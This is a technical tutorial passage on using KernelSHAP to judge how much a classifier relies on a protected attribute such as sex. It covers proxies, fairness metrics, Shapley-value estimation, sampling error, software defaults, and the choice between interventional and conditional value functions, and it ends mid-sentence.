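# Using KernelSHAP to diagnose a classifier's dependence on a protected attribute: estimating, ranking and interpreting its importance

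## What is being diagnosed: reliance, proxies and disparity between groups

KernelSHAP estimates how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to one of the model's outputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it as a general-purpose tool that works on any model whose inputs an analyst can vary and whose outputs the analyst can read. Auditors and fairness researchers have since applied it to classifiers that make decisions about people. They compute each input's contribution for many of those people, average the absolute values, and rank the inputs, including protected attributes such as sex, race or age. They take a high rank for a protected attribute as a sign that the classifier depends on it, and sometimes as the reason the classifier treats groups unequally or makes too many mistakes.

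### Classifiers, protected attributes and proxies

The classifiers mostly work on tabular data, with one row per person and one column for each recorded characteristic, or feature. Another column, the label, holds the outcome to be predicted. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of an actuary at a parole board who collects the ages, sexes and educations of past parolees, with a label for whether a court convicted them again within five years. A learning algorithm finds patterns in these rows and produces a model that predicts the label from a new prisoner's features. Often the model first computes a score between 0 and 1, and a cutoff turns the score into a yes or a no. Below, $X$ stands for the features, $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $A$ for the protected attribute, which is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that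 law or policy restricts as a basis for decisions.

Deleting the column for $A$ before training often fails to prevent a classifier from depending on $A$, because other features carry information about it. Such features are called proxies. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode reveals a good deal about race. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, mention names on a CV, which reveal gender, and browsing histories, which reveal it in combination. They measure the strength of a dataset's proxies by training a second classifier to predict $A$ from all the other features. The better it predicts $A$, the more information about $A$ those features carry.

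A model doesn't necessarily use a feature as a proxy for $A$ just because the feature could serve as one. Tschantz calls the potential "capacity" and the actual use "use", and warns that capacity is so common that an auditor who went looking for it could accuse a great many features. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues make the same point in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024): a learning algorithm could very likely infer skin colour from photographs of faces, but a particular face-recognition model need not do so to anyone's disadvantage. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore defines proxy use as requiring both an association with $A$ and a causal influence on the output.

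### Reliance and disparity

Reliance means that the model's output changes when the attribute's recorded value changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Disparity means a difference between groups in the model's outputs or errors, whatever the cause. People easily confuse the two.

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick distinguish a classifier's reliance on gender from a correlation between gender and its decisions. Their example is a moving company that uses a classifier to screen job applicants. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. The classifier approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. So the classifier ignores gender,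 even though its rejections correlate strongly with being a woman. The distinction matters in practice because an employer might be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

The same researchers tested this on real data, the Adult dataset of US census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A logistic regression with gender among its inputs gave men and women positive predictions at rates that differed by 0.286. When they retrained it without gender, its reliance on gender was zero by construction, but the gap was 0.295. Removing gender widened the gap from 0.302 to 0.377 for a decision tree and narrowed it slightly, from 0.315 to 0.302, for a random forest.

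Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show with a little algebra where the influence goes. Suppose that loan clerks have been setting interest rates by the rule $y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$, where $x_1$ is the applicant's relative salary and $z$ encodes race, with positive values for White applicants. A linear model trained on all the features recovers this rule. Now delete $z$, and let the postcode variable $x_2$ correlate with it to degree $r$. Training then yields

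$$\hat y = \beta_0 - x_1 - r\,x_2 .$$

The formula now uses postcode instead of race, with a weight proportional to postcode's correlation with race, even though the clerks' rule never involved postcode.

A classifier can also rely on a protected attribute without producing disparity between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repair an unfair score by giving each group its own cutoff. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups. This direct reliance on group membership evens out the error rates.

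Reliance and disparity roughly correspond to the legal concepts of direct and indirect discrimination. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) defines direct discrimination as discrimination on the basis of a protected ground, and indirect discrimination as a practice that looks neutral but ends up discriminating against people with a protected characteristic. In the US, these are called disparate treatment and disparate impact. The correspondence is imperfect in both cases. A disparity is lawful if the deployer can justify it as proportionate. For example, Weerts and colleagues imagine a ride-hailing company arguing that a facial recognition system with uneven error rates is the only feasible way to keep passengers safe. Direct discrimination can also occur under EU law when there is no column for $A$. The EU's Court of Justice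 has held that a decision based on pregnancy discriminates on grounds of sex, because the two are inextricably linked.

### Measuring disparity

Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, observe that most fairness metrics concern outcomes and few concern the decision process. The simplest outcome metric is demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions in both groups:

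$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

This takes no account of who really belongs in the positive class. If the true outcome is more common in one group, even a perfect classifier violates demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds partly for that reason:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1, Y = y), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}.$$

For $y = 1$, this compares true positive rates (TPR), the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels positive. For $y = 0$, it compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of truly negative people whom the classifier labels positive.

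Auditors usually want to know how far a classifier falls short of equality. The average odds difference is the mean of the two gaps:

$$\frac{(FPR_{\text{unpriv}} - FPR_{\text{priv}}) + (TPR_{\text{unpriv}} - TPR_{\text{priv}})}{2},$$

where the subscripts mark the unprivileged and the privileged group. The fairness toolkit AIF360 computes it this way. So do Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, a comparison of 14 classifiers, though they call the quantity equal odds difference. They treat women as the unprivileged group.

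Take an invented classifier that predicts whether people have a job, and try it on 100 women and 100 men:

| Group | Employed, predicted employed | Employed, predicted not | Not employed, predicted employed | Not employed, predicted not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 24 | 16 | 12 | 48 |
| Men | 48 | 12 | 4 | 36 |

The classifier labels 36% of the women and 52% of the men as employed, so it misses demographic parity by 16 percentage points. The true positive rate is 24/40 = 0.60 for women and 48/60 = 0.80 for men. The false positive rate is 12/60 = 0.20 for women and 4/40 = 0.10 for men. Subtracting the men's rates from the women's gives differences of 0.10 in the false positive rate and −0.20 in the true positive rate, so the average odds difference is (0.10 − 0.20)/2 = −0.05.

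That looks mild only because the two gaps have opposite signs. If the classifier wrongly labelled six more of the jobless women as employed, their false positive rate would rise to 0.30 and the average odds difference would be exactly zero. Yet the classifier would still wrongly label 40% of employed women as jobless, compared with 20% of employed men. A developer discussing fairness software on GitHub pointed out that AIF360's definition lets the two differences "cancel out". AIF360 also has a function called average odds error, which averages the absolute gaps. It gives 0.15 for the table above and 0.20 after the change. Ghosh and colleagues used the signed version, so a value near zero in their results is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears.

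All these metrics use only three columns, $Y$, $\hat Y$ and $A$. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, and they proved that two situations can have the same joint distribution of these columns even though the dependencies among the variables differ and one situation strikes people as fair and the other as unfair. No oblivious test can distinguish such situations. Finding out whether a model relies on $A$ requires examining how it turns features into predictions.

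### Dividing a prediction among the features

Feature attribution methods split a prediction into parts, one for each feature. Such an explanation is local, because it concerns a single person's prediction. A global explanation uses one number per feature to describe the model's behaviour over a whole population. The two can differ widely, since sex might matter greatly for one applicant and hardly at all for the next. KernelSHAP produces local attributions, and auditors turn them into a global ranking by averaging their absolute values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe another global method, SAGE, which divides up the model's predictive performance instead of its individual outputs.

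What KernelSHAP estimates is the Shapley value, a concept from the theory of cooperative games, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the features are the players. The analyst first needs a value function $v$, which gives the model's expected output when only some subset $S$ of the features, a coalition, is known. (How to treat the unknown features is a choice, and Sarpong and Commey consider it often the most consequential one.) With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

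$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the expected output when $i$ is revealed, taken over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the features revealed before $i$ are exactly those in $S$.

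As an illustration, let a model use sex, age and schooling to compute a score for one woman. With nothing known about her the expected score is 0.50, and with everything known it is 0.66. The contribution of sex depends on what came before:

| Known before sex | Score before | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 1/3 |
| Age | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 1/6 |
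| Schooling | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 1/6 |
| Age and schooling | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.09 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum is −0.07, so being recorded as a woman lowered her score by 0.07. The same calculation gives +0.095 for age and +0.135 for schooling.

The three attributions add up to 0.16, the difference between 0.50 and 0.66. This illustrates efficiency, which means that the attributions sum to the difference between the value with no features known and the value with all features known. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every coalition receive equal values. The null player property means that a feature that never changes $v$ receives zero. Linearity means that the Shapley values for a weighted sum of value functions are the same weighted sum of the Shapley values for each function. For a forest that averages its trees' scores, each feature's attribution is therefore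 the average of its attributions across the trees.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule has all four properties. Take a game that has value 1 if the coalition contains every member of some set $T$, and 0 otherwise. The null player property assigns 0 to every player outside $T$, and symmetry with efficiency assigns $1/|T|$ to each member. Every value function with $v(\varnothing) = 0$ is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the attributions for all of them. (Subtracting the baseline prediction from $v$ makes $v(\varnothing) = 0$ without changing any attribution.) Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different set of properties. One of these, consistency, matters when comparing models. It requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition in the new model as in the old one.

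The null player property assigns zero to any attribute that never changes $v$. It is the most attractive of the Shapley properties for an audit, but an attribute that the model ignores can still change $v$. Under some value functions, learning a person's sex changes the expected output even of a model that has no access to sex, because sex helps predict the other features.

### What the rank is supposed to explain

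Researchers considered this application before KernelSHAP existed. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), Datta, Datta and colleagues proposed that one could deem a classifier fair if certain features had little influence, and wrote that high gender influence "may indicate discrimination". Their measure, which is not the Shapley value, counts how often a change in one feature flips the classification. They arrived at this measure after proving that, in their setting, additivity together with symmetry and the null player property forces every influence to zero. They tried an extension of it on Google's advertising system, with 1,200 simulated users who declared different genders, ages and languages. Gender scored 0.124 overall, age 0.120 and language 0.141. Language had the strongest effect on any single ad, a Spanish ad that Google served only to users who had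 chosen Spanish. Such targeting is hardly objectionable, but the result does suggest that the measure picks up real dependence.

The following year, Datta, Sen and Zick applied the Shapley value to individual decisions. In one test case, an experimental predictive-policing classifier had flagged a man even though he had no history of drug use or smoking. They found that race, age and gender had influenced the result most.

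Ghosh and colleagues used KernelSHAP attributions to help diagnose why 14 classifiers, 12 of them designed with fairness in mind, performed unevenly across four datasets. In four classifiers with consistently poor accuracy or fairness, sex had more weight than other features, which, they wrote, "may point to the root cause" of the problems.

The rank is meant to help determine whether a classifier's use of the protected attribute causes its unfairness or inaccuracy. That use is the cause only if the model relies substantially on the attribute and this reliance produces the errors or the gap between groups. The rank bears on the degree of reliance but much less directly on the gap, as an experiment by Datta, Sen and Zick shows. For an income classifier trained on the Adult data, they measured each feature's influence on the predictions and, separately, on the gap between the sexes. Sex ranked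 ninth of 13 features by influence on the predictions, so an auditor who saw only that ranking would have had little reason to suspect it. Yet randomising sex cut the gap by 0.07, more than randomising any other feature except marital status, which cut it by 0.09.

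## Estimating the attributions with KernelSHAP

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition, and $M$ features form $2^M$ coalitions. (Most papers on KernelSHAP write $M$ for the number of features, which is $d$ in the formula above.) The 13 features of the Adult income classifier form 8,192 coalitions, but 50 features would form more than $10^{15}$, far too many to evaluate. KernelSHAP therefore evaluates only some of the coalitions and fits a linear regression to their values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values when it includes every coalition. With only a sample, the coefficients are estimates, and their errors can move a protected attribute up or down the ranking.

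### From one person to a set of attributions

For each person, the algorithm takes five steps.

1. Draw a set of coalitions. The sampler in *RelShap* (2026) first draws the number $s$ of present features, from 1 to $M-1$, and then picks a random subset of that size. If the analyst asks for more than the $2^M-2$ coalitions that exist between the empty and the full one, the sampler takes them all.
2. Turn each coalition into hybrid rows. A hybrid row has the explained person's values for the present features and the values of some row of background data for the absent ones. For the coalition of sex and income, it combines her sex and income with someone else's postcode.
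3. Query the model on the hybrid rows and average the outputs over the background rows. The average estimates $v(S)$, so it depends on which background rows the analyst chose.
4. Give each coalition of size $s$ the weight
$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)} .$$
5. Find the attributions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ that minimise
$$\sum_{S} \pi(|S|)\Bigl(v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing).$$

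Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the baseline, the model's average output over the background data, and $v(N)$ is its output for the person. The constraint arises because the weight formula divides by zero at $s=0$ and $s=M$. The weight is therefore infinite, and the regression has to fit the empty and full coalitions exactly. Some programs use a very large finite weight instead, such as $10^6$ in *MotionBench-XAI* (2026).

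An analyst who draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to $\pi$ has already applied the kernel and shouldn't apply it again in the regression. As Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, explain, a coalition that comes up $K$ times then simply gets weight $K$. (Their R package, shapr, implements an extended KernelSHAP.)

The kernel gives much more weight to very small and very large coalitions than to mid-sized ones. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has weight 0.1 and a coalition of five has weight 0.0014, a ratio of 70 to 1. There are more coalitions of five, which partly offsets this, but a sampler that follows the kernel still draws size 1 or 9 about 39% of the time and size 5 about 7%.

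These weights may look arbitrary, but no others would do. Suppose that $v(S)$ rises by one unit and every other coalition keeps its value. By the Shapley formula, each member of $S$ gains $(s-1)!\,(M-s)!/M!$ and each feature outside $S$ loses $s!\,(M-s-1)!/M!$. A member therefore gains on a non-member by

$$\frac{(s-1)!\,(M-s)!}{M!} + \frac{s!\,(M-s-1)!}{M!} = \frac{M}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)} .$$

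If a regression includes all coalitions and weights them only by size, the same rise in a coalition's value increases its members' attributions relative to those of non-members in proportion to the coalition's weight. The weights must therefore be proportional to the right-hand side to reproduce the Shapley values, and the weights given by $\pi$ are. Both sets of attributions have the same total, so they agree once all the differences between features do.

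### Three features worked by hand

Let a model score a woman using sex (S), income (I) and postcode (P), and suppose that the queries have produced these values:

| Present features | Value | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| S | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| I | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| P | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| S and I | 0.52 | +0.02 |
| S and P | 0.36 | −0.14 |
| I and P | 0.56 | +0.06 |
| S, I and P | 0.42 | −0.08 |

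For sex, the Shapley formula gives $-0.06/3 - 0.10/6 - 0.10/6 - 0.14/3 = -0.10$. It gives 0.09 for income and −0.07 for postcode. Sex ranks first by absolute value, narrowly ahead of income.

KernelSHAP switches several features off at once in most coalitions, and the regression estimates all the attributions jointly. People often describe it incorrectly as removing features "one by one" and recording how the output changes. It is easy to get this impression from the documentation of SHAP, Lundberg's Python library, which explains a feature's impact as the change in output when that feature goes missing. Removing features one at a time from the full set would give −0.14 for sex, +0.06 for income and −0.10 for postcode. These numbers add up to −0.18 instead of −0.08, and they put postcode ahead of income.

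With three features, the kernel gives all six intermediate coalitions the same weight, 1/3, so it is possible to do the regression by hand. The attributions must sum to −0.08. Sex and income together account for +0.02, which leaves −0.10 for postcode. In this way, every two-feature coalition yields an estimate for the feature it lacks:

| Feature | Estimate from the feature alone | Estimate from the other two | Mean |
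|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| Income | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Postcode | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Least squares picks the means. They already add up to −0.08, so the constraint changes nothing, and the result matches the Shapley formula.

Suppose the analyst now evaluates only four of the six coalitions, S, I, P and SI, and weights them equally. Sex and income have one estimate each, −0.06 and +0.12, while postcode still has two, with a mean of −0.07. These values sum to −0.01, which is 0.07 too high. To correct the total, the regression lowers the attributions of sex and income by 0.028 each and that of postcode by only 0.014, because postcode has twice as many estimates. The attributions become −0.088 for sex, 0.092 for income and −0.084 for postcode. Sex has dropped to second place, although the model and the woman are the same.

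A different set of four coalitions avoids this problem: S and its complement IP, and I and its complement SP. Sex and income now each have both of their estimates, so their attributions are −0.10 and 0.09, and the constraint leaves −0.07 for postcode. All three are exact, even though the analyst never evaluated postcode alone or the coalition SI.

This works because the model has no three-way interaction. On its own, sex lowers the score by 0.06. The separate effects of sex and income add up to +0.06, but together they change the score by only +0.02, so their interaction is −0.04. The interaction between sex and postcode is also −0.04. The Shapley value splits an interaction equally between the features involved, so sex gets $-0.06 - 0.02 - 0.02 = -0.10$. Neither interaction occurs when sex is the only feature present, and both occur in full when it joins the other two. The mean of these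 two cases therefore contains half of each interaction, which is the share that the Shapley value assigns to sex.

With a three-way interaction, regression on the two complementary pairs of coalitions no longer gives the exact Shapley values. If the value of the full coalition rises from 0.42 to 0.45, the three features together add 0.03 beyond what single features and pairs of features explain. The Shapley value gives each feature a third of that 0.03, so the attributions are −0.09 for sex, 0.10 for income and −0.06 for postcode. Regression on the two pairs of coalitions gives half of it to sex, half to income and none to postcode, so the attributions are −0.085, 0.105 and −0.07. Regression on all six coalitions still gives the exact values.

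### Sampling error

Most of KernelSHAP's error is random rather than systematic. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explained a single census-income prediction 250 times with fresh samples of coalitions and found that nearly all of the error was variance, not bias. They also devised a provably unbiased version, but on the census data it needed about 30 times as many coalitions to reach the same accuracy, so they recommend the original. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, point out that the original can't be strictly unbiased, because there is always a chance that a random sample contains too few distinct coalitions to determine the coefficients. In their numerical example the bias was negligible.

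They also proved that the estimates become normally distributed around the true values as the sample grows, with a standard error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ sampled coalitions. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many coalitions. In an example with four features, the theoretical standard errors already matched simulated ones at 256 draws. An analyst can use these standard errors to attach a confidence interval to an attribution, which the original method didn't offer.

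The size of the error depends mostly on how strongly the features interact. If the value function is purely additive, as with the log-odds of a logistic regression, the linear regression fits it perfectly, and the estimates are exact once the sample determines the coefficients. If features interact, no additive function fits all the coalitions, so the estimates depend on which ones the analyst sampled. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) tested KernelSHAP on artificial games with ten players and interactions among up to three of them. With 512 coalitions, half of the total, the estimates had an error of 0.085, compared with 0.010 for a method designed to capture interactions. KernelSHAP did well on purely additive games.

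Errors of this kind also affect rankings. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), KernelSHAP's ranking from 128 coalitions had an average correlation of 0.668 with its ranking from 1,024 coalitions. With 512 coalitions, the average correlation was 0.842.

### Drawing coalitions in pairs

The simplest improvement is to pair the samples, as in the worked example. Whenever the sampler draws a coalition, it also takes the complement, so every feature is present exactly once in each pair. Covert and Lee compared the number of coalitions needed for a given accuracy on four datasets. Without pairing, KernelSHAP needed 12.7 times as many on the census data, 2.5 times as many on the breast cancer data, and about nine times as many on average across the four.

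Theory supports pairing less strongly than these numbers do. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that, in large samples, estimates from $n$ pairs never have a higher variance than estimates from $n$ single coalitions. But the pairs take twice as many queries, so this result alone doesn't show that pairing saves queries. Covert and Lee did prove that pairing reduces variance for the same number of queries, but only for their unbiased version of KernelSHAP and under a condition on the value function. The better evidence comes from many experiments.

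Mayer and Wüthrich also generalised the exact result from the worked example. If no interaction involves more than two features and each pair adds new information, $M-1$ pairs are enough to give exact Shapley values. For 13 features, this requires 24 coalitions instead of 8,190. A sum of decision trees that each use at most two features meets the interaction condition if the analyst explains the sum itself. Comparing different sets of pairs tests this condition, since their answers can differ only if some interaction involves three or more features. Witter and Musco's *PolySHAP* extends the idea by fitting a polynomial with interaction terms instead of a linear function, which gave better estimates on various benchmark datasets.

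Even with pairing, interactions among the other features add noise to the estimate for a protected attribute such as sex when its own effect on the score is purely additive, because the regression estimates all the attributions jointly. Permutation sampling, an alternative method, avoids this problem. It reveals the features one at a time in a random order, then again in the reverse order, and a single such pass gives the additive feature its exact value. However, a pass requires about $2M$ queries, while a pair of coalitions requires two. When Mayer and Wüthrich adjusted for this difference in an example with ten interacting features, KernelSHAP performed better.

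Random draws introduce another avoidable error. Two coalitions of the same size should have the same weight, but one may be drawn three times and the other once. Jullum and colleagues describe a correction that replaces these counts with weights calculated from the kernel and the probability that each coalition is drawn at least once. Combined with pairing, it matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% as many coalitions.

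### Drawing coalitions by leverage

Sampling in proportion to the kernel is only a rule of thumb. Statisticians who can afford to observe only some rows of a large regression often sample them by leverage, a measure of how much a row can influence the fit. Calculating leverage normally requires the whole table, which here would have $2^M-2$ rows. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found a shortcut. Once the constraint is built into the regression, the leverage of a coalition of size $s$ is simply

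$$\ell(S) = \binom{M}{s}^{-1}.$$

The coalitions of each size have a total leverage of 1, so each size should be drawn equally often. With ten features, sizes 1 and 9 then make up 22% of the draws instead of 39%. The regression reweights each coalition to correct for the changed probabilities, so it still estimates the same Shapley values.

Musco and Witter tested this method, Leverage SHAP, on eight datasets, using tree models for which a specialised algorithm can compute the exact Shapley values. On the Adult data, with ten coalitions per feature, they obtained these median errors:

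| Method | Squared error relative to the squared length of the attribution vector | Error as a share of that length |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP without refinements | 0.0412 | 20% |
| KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | 0.0049 | 7% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.0010 | 3% |

Across all the datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the library's version. Most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP comes from refinements that the library already includes. One of these, pairing, cut the error by a factor of four or more on its own. The library also takes every coalition of a given size when the budget allows, instead of drawing coalitions at random with repeats.

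The percentages in the table understate the relative error for a protected attribute, because they are fractions of the length of the whole attribution vector, which a few strong features dominate. If sex contributes little to a prediction, an error of 7% of that length could be larger than its entire attribution.

### How many coalitions are enough

Musco and Witter proved that with on the order of $M \log M + M/\epsilon$ evaluations, the regression's squared misfit over all coalitions is very probably at most $1+\epsilon$ times the minimum. The squared error of the attributions is then at most $\epsilon\gamma$ times the squared length of the exact attribution vector, where $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive function fits the values. A model with strong interactions has a large $\gamma$, so it needs more coalitions. KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Musco and Witter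 first submitted their paper, but later work has supplied one.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, asked when the large-sample theory starts to apply. They split the squared error into a leading term, which falls in proportion to $1/n$, and a remainder. Drawing on the order of $M \log^4 M$ coalitions with KernelSHAP, or $M \log^2 M$ with Leverage SHAP, is enough to make the remainder negligible. Both grow far more slowly than $2^M$. But the bounds leave out constant factors, so an auditor can't use them to calculate how many coalitions to draw when $M = 30$, for example. And when the $1/n$ rule first becomes reliable, the error may still be too large to rank two features with similar importance.

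Measuring the error during the run is more useful in practice. Covert and Lee propose stopping once the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction $t$, say 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. Because the variance falls as $1/n$, the analyst can also forecast how many coalitions that will take. If the largest standard error is 4% of the gap after 500 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 8,000 in total.

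In the worked example the gap is $0.09 - (-0.10) = 0.19$, so sampling would stop at a standard error of 0.0019. That is precise enough to separate sex from income, whose absolute values differ by 0.01. It wouldn't be if they differed by only 0.001, because the rule bases the precision on the overall spread of the attributions, not on the difference between adjacent features in the ranking.

### Software defaults

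Many analysts use the SHAP library's default number of coalitions, which is $2M + 2048$ for $M$ features. With up to 11 features, this is enough to cover every coalition, since 11 features have only 2,046 besides the empty and full ones. With 12 features, the default covers about half of the coalitions (2,072 of 4,094), and with 20 features it covers 0.2%.

Another default can understate a protected attribute's importance. Before the final regression, SHAP selects features with a lasso-type method, which penalises the total absolute size of the coefficients (the L1 penalty) and so pushes weak ones to exactly zero. Since version 0.47.0, the default setting `num_features(10)` has kept only ten features for each explained prediction. With 13 features, at least three receive an attribution of exactly zero for every person, whether or not the model uses them. A protected attribute with a modest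 effect could easily be among them, and the zeros would lower its average importance. The limit applies to columns, so fewer features are enough to reach it when one of them, such as marital status, is encoded as several 0/1 columns.

Dropping a feature also changes the attributions of the others, because they still have to add up to the same total. If the selection step dropped postcode from the worked example, the regression would split its −0.07 equally between sex and income, returning −0.135 for sex and 0.055 for income. Their order would stay the same, but sex would appear more than twice as important as income, although their true attributions are nearly equal in size. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) warns more generally that penalties and feature selection can stabilise a regression that has too little data, but that the result may no longer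 represent the Shapley value.

Older versions of SHAP defaulted to `"auto"`, which selected features only if the sample covered less than 20% of the coalitions. With the standard number of coalitions, that happens when there are 14 or more features. SHAP has deprecated this setting, but Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide still lists it as the default in the Alibi library. Two analysts could therefore get different attributions for the same model and background data. To switch the selection off, an analyst can set `l1_reg` to `False` in Alibi or set `num_features` to the full number of columns in SHAP.

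The R package *kernelshap* has different defaults. According to its RDocumentation page, its exact mode is fast for up to eight features. With more features, it evaluates some coalitions exhaustively and samples the others until the standard errors are small enough. The Python library shapiq leaves pairing off by default in its implementation of unbiased KernelSHAP.

### The cost in model queries

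Nearly all the computing time goes into querying the model rather than fitting the regression. The number of queries is the number of people multiplied by the number of coalitions and the number of background rows. For 1,000 people, 12 features, 100 background rows and SHAP's default of 2,072 coalitions, the model has to score about 207 million hybrid rows. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial tool that combines KernelSHAP with tests for bias, and reports that customers had found existing open-source software frustratingly slow.

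An analyst can save queries by using fewer coalitions, fewer background rows or fewer people, but each makes the results less precise in a different way. Treating all the columns of an encoded characteristic as a single player reduces the number of coalitions without adding sampling error. For tree ensembles and linear models, Seldon recommends specialised algorithms, which are faster and more accurate.

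For the small tables common in fairness research, though, the best option is often to evaluate every coalition. This takes about twice as much computation as SHAP's default with 12 features, and about four times as much with 13. If the analyst also switches off feature selection, the attributions are exact Shapley values for the chosen background rows. They stay the same when the program is run again with those rows, but would still change with a different set.

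## Setting up the explanation: background data, absent features and model output

A model's prediction can have several sets of exact Shapley values, because the value function is not part of the model. The analyst chooses what replaces the features absent from a coalition, which people to include in the background data, and whether to explain the model's score or its final decision. Changing any of these choices can turn a zero attribution for a protected attribute into a large one.

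### Two ways to fill in absent features

KernelSHAP normally takes the values of absent features from the background data without regard to the present ones. This is the interventional value function:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the explained person's values for the present features, and $X_{\bar S}$ for randomly drawn values of all the others. The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution among people who share the present values:

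$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose that sex is the only present feature and the explained person is a woman. The interventional version combines her sex with the incomes of men and women alike, while the conditional version uses only women's incomes. The two agree if the features are independent. (Many papers call the first version marginal or off-manifold, and the second observational or on-manifold.)

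Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional function. But KernelSHAP assumes that the features are independent (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*), so in practice it computes interventional values. Most of the common packages do the same, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Yet *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. If an audit reports only "SHAP values", readers therefore can't tell whether they are conditional or interventional.

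### An unused attribute and its proxy

Let the model be $f(x) = x_2$. The protected attribute $x_1$ is among the inputs, but the model ignores it. Both features are standard normal, and their correlation is 0.8, so $x_2$ is a strong proxy for $x_1$. There are four coalitions:

| Present features | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | $0.8x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |
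| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | $x_2$ | $x_2$ |

The columns differ only where $x_1$ is present alone. Among people with a given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is the correlation times $x_1$, which is $0.8x_1$. With two features, the Shapley value is the mean of a feature's effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes second. The interventional attributions are therefore $\phi_1 = 0$ and $\phi_2 = x_2$, while the conditional ones are

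$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.8x_1 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_2 - x_2) = 0.4x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_2 - 0.8x_1) = x_2 - 0.4x_1.$$

So the unused attribute receives half the correlation times its value, and the proxy loses the same amount.

A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a mean absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.798\sigma$. The interventional importances are therefore 0 for the attribute and 0.798 for the proxy. In the conditional case, the attribute's contribution, $0.4x_1$, has a standard deviation of 0.4, so its importance is 0.319. The proxy's contribution, $x_2 - 0.4x_1$, has a variance of $1 + 0.16 - 2(0.4)(0.8) = 0.52$ and a standard deviation of 0.721, so its importance is 0.575. As the correlation approaches 1, the two conditional importances converge.

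This doesn't violate the null player property, because $x_1$ does change $v_{\text{cond}}$, even though it never changes $f$.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional attribution for any linear model $f = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ with standardised features and correlation $\rho$:

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

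Now suppose that a developer wants to offset the proxy and changes the model to $f = x_2 - 0.4x_1$. The new model does rely on the attribute. The formula gives $\phi_1 = 0.16x_2$, and the importances become:

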